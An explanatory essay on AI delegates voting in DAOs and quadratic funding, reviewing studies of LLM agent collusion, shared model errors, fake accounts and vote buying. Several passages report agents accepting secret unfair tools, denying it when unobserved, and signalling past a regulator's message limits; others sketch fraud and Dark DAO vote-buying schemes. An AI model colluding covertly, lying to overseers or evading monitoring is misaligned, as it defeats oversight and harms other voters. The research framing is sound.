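Across the study, the agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end. Voters broke 39 per cent of them and managers 33 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. A contract like the one in the Stanford chamber would have forced both sides to deliver. It is unclear whether the deals affected who won, since groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and did not report how much the results varied, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

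Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a ready-made way to collude rather than leaving them to come up with their own deals. The agents played two four-player games. One was a bluffing card game, and in the other, players picked apples from an orchard that stopped producing if nobody cleaned the river. An agent could accept a private channel to another player, or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. The offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

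Ten of the twelve models accepted the openly unfair offers at least 98 per cent of the time, and only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Four newer models varied in how they responded to the openly unfair offers. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6 per cent of the time and the hints 68 per cent, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and never the hints. With neutral wording and no mention of an observer, all four accepted the channel every time. A delegate that turns down a deal labelled as cheating may accept the same deal if the other side calls it a partnership.

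In the card game, pairs of small open models used the private channel to promise not to challenge each other's bluffs. They challenged other players' claims 31 per cent of the time instead of 98 per cent, and their scores roughly tripled.

Asking delegates whether they have colluded may not help much. Zeng and Rudzicz later asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. Three of the four sometimes denied it when the observer could see only their answer, and Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time. Denials were rare when the observer could check the record.

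Refusals by other agents prevented many deals. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's attempts led to an alliance. In a real vote, a delegate would probably learn which partners were willing and stop asking the others.

These results come from games, and people don't usually object to bluffing in a card game. The researchers had also told the agents to maximise their scores. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time, though it still always accepted the private channel.

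Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied a setting in which secret deals are clearly wrong. Five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal over 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. When sellers running on GPT-4.1 could message one another, they asked for similar prices, mostly above $90. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 when the sellers could not communicate.

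However, their total profit was lower on average, at $451 instead of $613, probably because they lost trades by holding out for higher prices. Profits varied so much between sessions that this difference may be due to chance.

The researchers then told the sellers that a regulator was monitoring their messages, and the average price fell to $86.24. When the regulator caught them colluding and limited their messages to five characters, some kept signaling with symbols such as a downward arrow. In other sessions, the sellers received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them unless they kept their profit margins up. The average price rose to $96.26, and was almost the same ($96.16) when the regulator was also watching. A principal who demands results above all else could therefore cancel out the effect of oversight.

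### Why high prices do not prove collusion

Agrawal and colleagues looked for collusion in the sellers' prices and had another language model score the sellers' written reasoning for signs of coordination. Neither method shows whether anything was keeping the sellers at a common price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that a cartel exists only if its members punish anyone who cheats. Two neighbouring shops might both charge double what they pay for their goods because each knows that if it cut its prices, the other would respond by cutting its prices too. Customers would see the same prices if both owners were simply in the habit of doubling their costs.

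To tell these cases apart, Tran and Yu copy a simulated market while it is running. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one period, and they compare its rival's reaction with what the rival does in the original. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference should come from the price cut. If both agents charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival enforcing a cartel will cut its own price enough to make cheating unprofitable. Even without a cartel, a seller interested only in its current profit would match 29 to 44 per cent of the cut, so the researchers look for a stronger response.

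The researchers trained one version of a small Qwen model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. They then paired each version with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Next, the researchers forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10 per cent. In the pair trained against the copying rival, the other agent did not react, and the cut paid off. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, the other agent matched the cut in full, and the agent that cut first lost money. Prices and profits alone would not have shown that only this second pair was enforcing a cartel. The enforcement was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent still paid off.

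Among nine pricing agents given instructions but no such training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Other agents wrote about price wars but never started one. Scores based on an agent's written reasoning, like those in the auction study, may therefore overstate collusion.

Researchers could run a similar test on delegates by copying a series of simulated funding rounds, making Mira's delegate skip one donation to Jonas's project, and seeing whether his delegate stops supporting her project. If it did, its support had probably depended on getting something in return. If it kept supporting her project, it may have valued the project anyway. Pasquini's records of reciprocal donations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

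A test that looks for delegates punishing one another for cheating would miss a deal enforced by a contract, because nobody can cheat on it. Investigators would have to find the contract or trace the payments. If they found neither, and saw no punishment, the delegates might be voting alike without any agreement.

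## Delegates that vote alike without any agreement

Two delegates that run on the same model can cast the same ballot without exchanging a message. A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses based on what it reads, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model given a vague instruction votes for a new library 90 per cent of the time. Two copies with that instruction will vote the same way 82 per cent of the time, and about 900 out of a thousand copies will vote for the library, whatever their principals think of it.

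Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this tendency by asking 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner or for differing from one. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
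|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models understood the last task and often wrote about choosing something obscure, but copies of a model tended to choose the same obscure thing. Telling them that their partner was an identical copy hardly helped. Having them list up to 100 answers and pick one at random worked much better, cutting agreement between copies to 12 per cent.

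Some of this likeness seems to come from training models to be helpful, which often means training them to favour the kinds of response that people rated more highly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after this training. It measured the correlation between errors made by copies of the same model, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The paper attributes this to the training concentrating a model's answers on whichever response people are most likely to prefer.

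### Whether this is collusion

Suppose ten founders each have 100 voice credits and a project of their own. Their delegates all run on one model, which spreads credits evenly when its instructions are vague, so each delegate gives 10 credits to each of the ten projects. The founders would cast the same ballots if they had all agreed to support one another. Every project gets about 32 votes, instead of the 10 it would get if each founder backed only their own.

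The argument from effects is that a group should treat the two cases alike, because founders outside the ten lose the same share of the money whether or not anyone planned it. But the same ballots could also be sincere. If harm to others were enough to count as collusion, any large group of people who wanted the same thing would be colluding.

The argument for looking only for agreements is that people choose to collude, and penalties can deter them because they can turn down a deal. A founder who picked a popular AI model had no deal to turn down and may not know which models the others use. The objection is that a group that looks only for agreements will miss the harm that delegates can cause without one.

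*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much could be missed by checking each bidder's bids separately. It studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders each bid between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 67 cents. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 50 cents, and the seller loses an average of 17 cents per sale. Yet each bidder's own bids are spread evenly between $0 and $1 in both cases.

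Audits of single bidders cannot detect this coordination if whatever links the bids varies independently from one auction to the next. Each bidder's record then follows exactly the same probabilities as an honest bidder's, so any test that looks at one record at a time flags both kinds of bidder equally often. A test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest bidders will also flag 5 per cent of coordinated ones, however many bids it examines.

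An auditor can compare bidders, but honest bidders may also bid alike. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions in which firms compete to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. The bids were already so similar that a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. They recommend counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. In one day's data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 separate operators.

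Xu and colleagues call such bidding collusion even if the bidders have never communicated. They point out that the supplier of a shared model could arrange the pattern and profit from it while the bidders act in good faith. A supplier who did this on purpose would deserve a penalty. Otherwise, it seems better to reserve "collusion" for agreements, because no penalty can deter people from a deal they never made. The group still has to deal with the harm, so it needs to find out how many separate judgements the ballots represent.

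### The effective number of voters

Suppose n voters answer a question that has a right answer, and the correlation between any two voters' errors is r. If σ² is the variance of one voter's error, a measure of how widely it varies, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

For m voters with independent errors, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that the n correlated ones are worth:

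m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

A thousand voters with r = 0.1 therefore count as about ten. Aksu (2026) derives the formula in *Odds Law* and points out that m can never exceed 1/r, so a million such voters would also count as about ten.

The formula describes how well errors cancel out in an average, which is not quite the same as how often a majority is right. Aksu proves that the majority in a large group will almost always be right if shared influences never make voters more likely to be wrong than right. But if shared influences do this on one proposal in twenty, the majority will get about one in twenty wrong, and adding voters will not change this.

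The formula suits a question such as whether borrowers will repay a loan, but if r is the correlation between ballots, it does not suit a vote on what people want. If a thousand residents want a library and their delegates all vote for it, the ballots are identical but none of them is a mistake. Counting them as ten votes would in effect take the vote away from 990 people.

The formula can still apply to preferences if the right answer for each delegate is the ballot its principal would endorse after thinking about it. A delegate's error is then the difference between that ballot and the one it cast. Measuring these errors requires asking the principals, because a thousand identical ballots could come from people who agree or from delegates that all made the same mistake.

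### How small leanings add up under quadratic voting

An example with invented numbers shows why shared errors matter so much under quadratic voting. Suppose 10,000 delegates vote on a library, and each casts about one vote too many or too few. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically off by √10,000, or 100 votes. Suppose the model they share also shifts every delegate's vote by 0.05 towards the library. This adds 500 votes, five times the typical effect of the independent errors, even though the shift is only a twentieth of the size of a typical individual error.

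Such a lean would be very hard to find by comparing delegates in pairs. If it favours different sides on different issues, the correlation between two delegates' errors is only about 0.0025. Even so, by the formula, the 10,000 voters are equivalent to fewer than 400 independent ones.

In the second example, a million people barely care whether a stadium is built, and their delegates each cast 0.1 votes for it by default. This costs each person 0.01 credits, or 10,000 credits in total, and produces 100,000 votes. The 1,000 people who live next to the site oppose the stadium. To match those votes, they must cast 100 each, which costs 10,000 credits per person and 10 million in total.

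The 0.1 votes are a problem because they came from the model. If the million people really did slightly prefer the stadium, QV would be working as intended, because many small interests can add up to a large one. People who barely care about an issue usually don't bother to vote on it, which keeps accidental preferences like this out of the count. A delegate removes that effort, and hardly anyone would check a ballot to recover a hundredth of a credit.

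Quadratic funding has the same weakness. If 10,000 delegates each give a project one cent by default, they donate $100 in total, and with a full match the project receives $1 million. A hundred people would have to give $100 each for the project to receive the same amount.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Several studies from 2026 measured how closely models' errors match. Begin and colleagues had small open models choose between a true and a false answer. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, maths solutions, code and answers to trick questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already settled.

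*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid in simulated auctions. The correlations in the table are averages, except for Li and Hai's figure for copies, which is a median.

| Study | Task | Copies of one model | Different models |
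|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Choosing the true answer | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Li and Hai | Approving or rejecting | about 1 | about 0.6 |
| Spiro | Forecasting | not measured | 0.77 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Judging as a panel | not measured | 0.39 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Estimating quantities | not comparable | about 0.65 |
| Xu and colleagues | Bidding | 0.05 | 0.00 |

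Small differences between rows mean little because the studies measured correlation in different ways. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between hidden scores behind the yes-or-no votes, which is usually higher than the correlation between the votes themselves.

Even at the lower figures for questions with right answers, the effective number of voters is much smaller than the actual number. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. In the study by Begin and colleagues, ten copies of a model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were equivalent to about the same number. A simulated prediction market with ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

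Spiro's figure of 0.77 probably makes the models look more alike than they are. He compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, but some of the 0.77 comes from unavoidable uncertainty about the events. He counts a forecast's error as the gap between the stated probability and what happened. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads would therefore always have the same error, and their errors would have a correlation of 1.

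The figures for bidding, by contrast, may be too reassuring, because Xu and colleagues removed everything that the visible details of each order could explain before they compared the bids. With delegates, the main worry is a shared response to the visible details of a proposal. This limits the comparison even for votes on matters of taste, which might seem closer to bidding than to forecasting. Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts match because competent models all approach the same truth, which doesn't exist for bids.

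A group that relied on the effective number alone could also underestimate how often all its delegates fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than their average correlation would suggest. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each developer's family.

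### What shared errors do to a committee

Groups often guard against bad decisions by requiring more approvals. Suppose a DAO makes a loan only if all five delegates on a committee approve it, and each delegate wrongly approves 25 per cent of bad loans. If their errors are independent, about one bad loan in a thousand gets through. If they always err on the same loans, one bad loan in four gets through, the same as with a single delegate.

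Majority voting also stops improving. In Li and Hai's model, a very large committee whose members are each right with probability p still makes the wrong decision with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the members' hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, roughly the average they found between open models from different families, the committee is wrong about 14 per cent of the time. One member alone would be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

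Li and Hai then tested whether knowing the correlations helps a committee decide how many approvals to require. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations from half of the items and tested the resulting thresholds on the other half. They scored the losses from wrong approvals and wrong rejections, weighting the two mistakes differently. Majority voting scored 60.3, where lower is better. Choosing the threshold according to the weight of each mistake, while assuming independent errors, lowered the score to 52.5. Also accounting for the correlations lowered it to 50.8.

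Most of the improvement therefore came from asking which mistake was worse, and a DAO could do that without measuring any correlations. Measuring them changed the best threshold in about 41 per cent of cases but improved the results only slightly more, because no threshold can recover information that no member has.

### When every delegate reacts to the same news

Delegates can also cause trouble by reacting to accurate information in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly choose between two identical roads. A road carrying n of the N drivers took 20 + 80 × n/N minutes, so the average trip was shortest, at 60 minutes, when the drivers split evenly.

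When the agents knew only their own past travel times, nearly all switched roads every day, and trips averaged 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before cut the average to 64 minutes. When the researchers also warned that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch to that road, about 96 per cent of the agents took the other road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that left the crowded road on its own would have saved 69 minutes, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

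Groups of 20 people who read the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split and averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced out. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If delegates are this predictable, people who decide for themselves may be able to gain at the expense of those who delegate.

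The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing shortened its trips under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its normal reasoning, crowded onto one road even when they read only the tip. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, and those instructions may have made the problem worse.

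Something similar could happen in a quadratic vote, where delegates that are sure a project will pass have reason to spend their credits elsewhere. A public forecast that the library was safe could lead them all to do this at once, and a second forecast warning of this could lead them all to move their credits back. The road experiment did not involve voting, but it shows that a message can make many agents react in the same way even when they keep seeing the bad results.

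In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, the same team, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), found a similar problem when agents shared two servers. In the final round, nine agents each had one job left. Server A could handle six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. All nine agents received the same accurate evidence that A was working again after a failure. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose A, so they finished about six jobs and left B idle or nearly idle. Agents running on the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

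Agents choosing independently could have finished 7.4 jobs on average if each had picked A with 74 per cent probability. Similarly, delegates that all respond to the same good evidence about one project could leave other projects short of money.

### Which remedies work

Mixing models helps somewhat. In the study by Begin and colleagues, replacing ten copies of one model with a mixture of two models raised the group's effective number from about 1.4 to 2.2. Choosing models from different developers may not be enough, since neither Li and Hai nor *Shared Item-Level Error* found clear evidence that models from the same family share more errors than other pairs do. Nobody has yet tested mixed models in the road experiment.

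Giving the agents different inputs also helped in some cases. Trips averaged 65 minutes when five of 20 drivers received the tip and warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, compared with 95 minutes when all 20 received the warning. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number without saying what it was for. The average number of finished jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.3 for Gemini. Giving all nine agents the same number did not work nearly as well, and Sol did worse than with no number. The numbers made little or no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

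Agents can reasonably use a random number to choose between servers, but it is a poor reason for a delegate to vote for a different project. The most useful way to vary delegates' inputs is to tell each one what its own principal wants. On the Habermolt platform, agents' opinions were less alike when the agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. Begin and colleagues also gave agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making the agents less accurate. But a delegate that plays a sceptic for a principal who isn't one may represent that person badly.

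Making each agent's choices more random can reduce the correlation without solving the problem. Begin and colleagues did this by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's output. The correlation fell to 0.45, but accuracy dropped by 4.4 percentage points. In the library example, if each delegate's independent error grows from one vote to three, the correlation falls to about a ninth of what it was. But the shared lean still adds 500 votes, and the independent errors now typically add or remove another 300.

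The opposite approach is to make delegates more alike but more accurate. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that having everyone use one algorithm is less harmful than many critics suppose. In their hiring example, the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. Similarly, when a budget is fixed, some projects go unfunded whichever models the delegates use. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single algorithm.

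The objection they take most seriously is the loss of independent information. They propose combining many algorithms into one, which could do at least as well as using them separately, although they are unsure whether this is practical. Delegates that all consulted the combined algorithm would vote more alike than before, but would make smaller errors where the models' biases differ. Biases common to all the models would remain, as would mistakes about what each principal wants. Some voting rules instead give less weight to voters who resemble one another, but these rules risk penalising people who sincerely agree.

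## Fake identities, bought votes and rules that resist them

Ten similar ballots may come from ten people who agree, ten people whose delegates share a model, one person with ten accounts, or ten people paid by the same buyer. Fake accounts and bought votes are old problems, but quadratic rules increase the reward for fake accounts. AI delegates make these accounts cheaper to run and make it easier for a buyer to check that a seller voted as agreed.

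### What extra accounts are worth

Suppose a voter has a budget of B credits under quadratic voting and splits it evenly over k accounts. Each account can spend B/k credits, which buys √(B/k) votes, so together they cast

k × √(B/k) = √(k × B)

votes. A single account would have cast √B, so splitting multiplies the voter's influence by √k. With 100 credits, one account casts 10 votes, four accounts cast 20 and a hundred cast 100. Voters who collude gain by the same factor, but they have to trust one another, while nobody needs to trust their own second account.

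If each token carries one vote, splitting tokens between accounts doesn't increase a person's votes. Someone with 100 tokens has 100 votes whether the tokens are in one account or fifty. Under quadratic voting, splitting a fixed budget evenly across k accounts multiplies a person's votes by √k. The gain is larger when organisers give every account free voice credits, because each new account brings its own budget. Four accounts with 100 credits each can cast a total of 40 votes, four times as many as one account.

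In quadratic funding, a person can use fake accounts to take money directly from the matching pool. Buterin and colleagues imagine a round that pays a tenth of the full match (α = 0.1), in which one person poses as 20 donors. Each account gives $1 to a project that is really the person's own bank account. They calculate that the project receives 0.1 × 20², or $40, which is double the $20 donated. Under the budget-limited formula, projects also keep nine-tenths of the donations, which adds $18 and brings the total to $58, nearly triple the original sum. They conclude that quadratic funding cannot work unless organisers control this kind of fraud.

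Recommended safeguards include identity checks, audits and fines much larger than the gain from fraud, because audits won't catch every case. If one fraud in ten is caught, the fine must exceed $380 for a scheme that earns $38 to lose money on average.

They also discuss letting people donate against a project, which subtracts the square root of each such donation from the project's total before the total is squared. An honest donor who spent $25 against the fake project would lower the project's total from 20 to 15 and its full funding from $400 to $225. But fake accounts could do the same to honest projects. If 20 of them gave $1 each against a project with 100 honest $1 donors, its full funding would fall from $10,000 to $6,400.

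### Cheap identities that look real

Opening many accounts has long been easy, but it was hard to make a hundred accounts look like a hundred people, with different interests, writing styles and donation histories. One person can now run many AI agents that each post in forums, make small donations over several months and answer a moderator's questions.

Registries for AI agents give an idea of what happens when identities cost almost nothing. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, report that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. They cite a study of agent reviews on three blockchains that flagged between 59.2 and 90.6 per cent of reviewers as likely members of coordinated campaigns, because their accounts had received their first money from the same source. More than 98 per cent of reviews included no evidence of a payment or a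 completed task. A single top score, which cost between about a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents to post, could lift a typical agent above a trust threshold of 90 out of 100.

A shared source of money does not prove that one person controls the accounts, since a platform might pay the first fees of all its new users. The evidence also concerns reviews rather than votes, but a vote that accepted the same identities would be open to the same abuse, with more money at stake.

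Figures from funding rounds are harder to interpret, because organisers can only count the fake accounts they catch. For instance, some of the reciprocal donations Pasquini found on Gitcoin could have come from one person running two projects.

### How software can enforce a sold vote

Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) gives three reasons why votes are hard to buy. Vote buying is usually a crime, the buyer may not pay, and a voter with a secret ballot can take the money and still vote as they like. Secrecy is especially useful because it protects even against buyers willing to break the law.

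Some early electronic voting systems weakened this protection by giving voters a receipt that proved how they had voted. Cryptographers responded with receipt-free systems, in which voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. They later defined a stricter standard, coercion resistance, for cases where someone tries to force a voter's choice.

Most blockchain votes meet neither standard, because anyone can look up how each account voted. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) argue that DAOs make vote buying legal, vote selling profitable and coercion easy. The law is less settled than that, but buying votes is technically simple. Hacking Distributed published a contract that accepted a holder's coins, voted yes with them, and returned them after the vote with a share of the buyers' money. Neither side could cheat, though anyone could see how many votes the contract had bought.

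Secure hardware can hide vote buying. Some chips can prove to a distant party which program they are running. A seller could use such a chip to run a wallet that lets them spend their money as usual but votes the way the buyer wants. The buyer's program, running on secure hardware too, would check the votes and pay the sellers. Hacking Distributed calls a group organised this way a Dark DAO. Outsiders could not tell how many people had joined, so even a rumour of a Dark DAO could damage trust in a vote. Someone who expected to lose could start a Dark DAO in the other side's favour to discredit the result.

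In 2018, there were practical obstacles to building a Dark DAO, a scheme for buying votes in secret, including the need for a licence from the chip maker Intel. Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that researchers from Cornell Tech and IC3 have since built working prototypes. Colebrander and Nave found no sign of a Dark DAO in Arbitrum, but this is weak evidence because a successful one would leave few signs.

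Payments that depend on the final count can make bribery very cheap. Suppose 101 people vote on a proposal that would bring each of them $10. A buyer who wants it to fail offers everyone $1 for a no vote, and raises this to $11 if exactly 51 people vote no, since each no vote is then decisive. A person whose vote is decisive gives up $10 by voting no but receives $11, and anyone else who votes no gains $1. Everyone therefore does better by voting no, whatever the others do. If all 101 accept, no single vote is decisive, so the buyer pays $101 to prevent $1,010 of benefit.

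People might refuse to sell their votes on principle or because they distrust the buyer. An AI agent instructed to maximise the payoff of the person it represents would have neither reason if a contract guaranteed the payment.

### Why a delegate's vote is easier to sell

A human voter can promise a buyer a yes vote, then secretly vote no. An AI delegate has written instructions and may keep a log of what it did, so a buyer could ask to write the instructions and see the log. The log alone wouldn't prove how the vote was cast, because the principal could show the buyer one delegate's log while a different delegate voted, or could override the delegate at the last minute. The buyer could prevent both by requiring the delegate to run on secure hardware that held the only copy of the voting key.

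Xia and colleagues point out that current methods cannot formally verify a language model with 13 billion parameters the way they can verify a simple program. But a vote buyer only needs to verify a short rule that overrides the model and votes yes on one proposal. The principal could keep using the delegate normally for everything else.

This conflicts with accountability, because principals need records to check whether their delegates represent them well. The conflict is smaller if the records are useful only to the principal. People who run their own delegate can trust an unsigned log on their own computer, but a vote buyer can't, because the seller could have faked it. If the company that hosts the delegate signs the log, the principal can show it to a buyer as proof of how the delegate voted.

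### Open vote markets

In some DAOs, people can buy votes openly. LobbyFi is a marketplace where token holders can delegate their voting power for income. Colebrander and Nave explain that LobbyFi pools these votes and sells them one proposal at a time. A buyer can pay a fixed price for the whole pool, or the two sides can bid against each other. If neither side reaches the minimum bid, the pool abstains.

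In April 2025 a buyer paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB tokens, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The tokens were worth more than $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15 per cent of their value. The buyer used the votes in an election for a seat on Arbitrum's oversight and transparency committee. The seat paid 66 ETH, according to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), so the votes cost less than 8 per cent of the pay.

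blocmates wrote that the purchase helped to secure the seat, but this is hard to confirm because the ballot was secret. Secrecy didn't prevent the sale, because the buyer was dealing with a platform that had a reputation to protect, rather than with thousands of strangers who could each have broken a promise.

The pool was large enough to affect an election but too small to decide the biggest Arbitrum proposals alone. Those drew about 195 million votes, roughly ten times the pool. LobbyFi's team also refused to sell votes on proposals it considered harmful, which gave the DAO some protection but made it depend on the team's judgement.

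blockful, in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, later announced that it had bought LobbyFi's votes in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. Another forum member said the price was 1.4 ETH. blockful, which works on governance security, said it wanted to demonstrate the risk and would resign if elected. Delegates who had not yet voted pushed blockful out of the six winning places. blockful estimated that guaranteeing a seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth $8.5 million.

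Critics said that blockful had endangered the network's reputation to create demand for its own research. The result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the delegates knew about the purchase. Votes were final, so only delegates with votes left could have opposed a buyer who stayed silent until the last minute.

Some people defend open vote markets because they put passive tokens to use and expose deals that would otherwise be private. Colebrander and Nave cite Tribe DAO, which voted to repay the victims of an $80 million theft and then reversed its decision. Two other crypto projects, which had lost about $21 million between them, offered more than $9 million to holders who supported repayment. The DAO then voted to repay everyone. The outcome may have been fair, but the payments worked because the two projects could afford them, and would have worked equally well for a worse cause.

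In Arbitrum's *DAO Discussion* thread on vote buying, delegates argued against banning LobbyFi. One proposal would have required buyers to spread purchased votes over several candidates instead of giving them all to themselves. This would have made it harder to buy a particular seat, but a buyer could have avoided the rule by paying token holders privately.

### Finding out who votes together

A count of accounts or tokens does not reveal fake identities or bought votes, since the tokens may seem to belong to many separate people. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, propose a measure that counts groups of voters with similar interests instead. Since interests are not directly visible, they estimate them from voting records. An algorithm sorts voters with similar records into blocs, and the simplest version of the measure is

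−log₂(largest bloc's share of the tokens).

If ten people each hold a tenth of the tokens and no two vote alike, the score is about 3.3. If six of them always vote together, their bloc holds 60 per cent of the tokens and the score falls to 0.74. Splitting one person's tokens among more accounts does not change the score as long as those accounts vote alike.

The researchers tested the measure on Uniswap, a DAO that holds a preliminary poll before each final vote. They expected more agreement in the final votes because the polls are meant to build it. The average score was 0.66 in the final votes and 0.78 in the polls, and a lower score indicates more agreement. These scores correspond to a largest bloc with about 63 per cent of the tokens in the final votes and 58 per cent in the polls.

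The measure's main limitation, also visible in this test, is that it treats all agreement as concentration of power. Voters may have agreed in the final round because the proposals had improved. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving less weight to proposals that almost everyone supports, such as security fixes, but this wouldn't distinguish bribed voters from people who share an unusual opinion.

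They also treat people who never vote as one large bloc, which delegation can break up. If the holders of half the tokens don't vote, and the smaller holders who do are split two to one in favour of a proposal, large holders need only about 12.6 per cent of all tokens to defeat it. AI delegates could vote for the absent half. But if those delegates all run on the same model and vote alike, they will form another large bloc.

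The measure also helps explain why automation matters for bribery. If a few people hold most of the tokens, a buyer can deal with just them, but if many people hold small amounts, the buyer has to reach thousands of them, which used to be impractical. Software can make thousands of small offers, and delegates can accept them without taking up their principals' time. Quadratic voting may make bribery cheaper still if it gives more weight to small holders who care little about the result and would sell for the same price as before.

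### Checking that every voter is a different person

Proof of personhood is a way for people to show that they are real and have not registered before. A person might show a government ID, have their eyes scanned, attend a meeting or get existing members to vouch for them, and then receive a digital credential. In the more private systems, a voter can prove that they hold an unused credential without revealing which one, and the voting software rejects any second ballot from the same credential. Each person could attach one agent to their credential as their delegate, however many agents they ran.

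This removes the √k gain from invented people. The drawbacks depend on the method. ID checks exclude people without papers, eye scans require trust in whoever runs the scanner, and meetings exclude people who cannot travel. Whoever replaces lost credentials could also issue false ones.

Proof of personhood does not stop real people from renting out their credentials. Suppose a DAO gives a holder of n tokens √n votes, and one person holds 256 tokens, which gives them 16 votes. That person lends 4 tokens to each of 63 real people and keeps 4. Software makes the borrowers vote as agreed and return the tokens afterwards. Each of the 64 accounts has two votes, so the lender controls 128 votes. That is eight (√64) times as many as before, even though every account belongs to a different person.

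Hacking Distributed warns that the same trade would work with any identity system in which users create their own keys. AI delegates could make the trade harder to notice, because giving a credential to an unknown program would once have looked suspicious but is a normal step in setting up a delegate.

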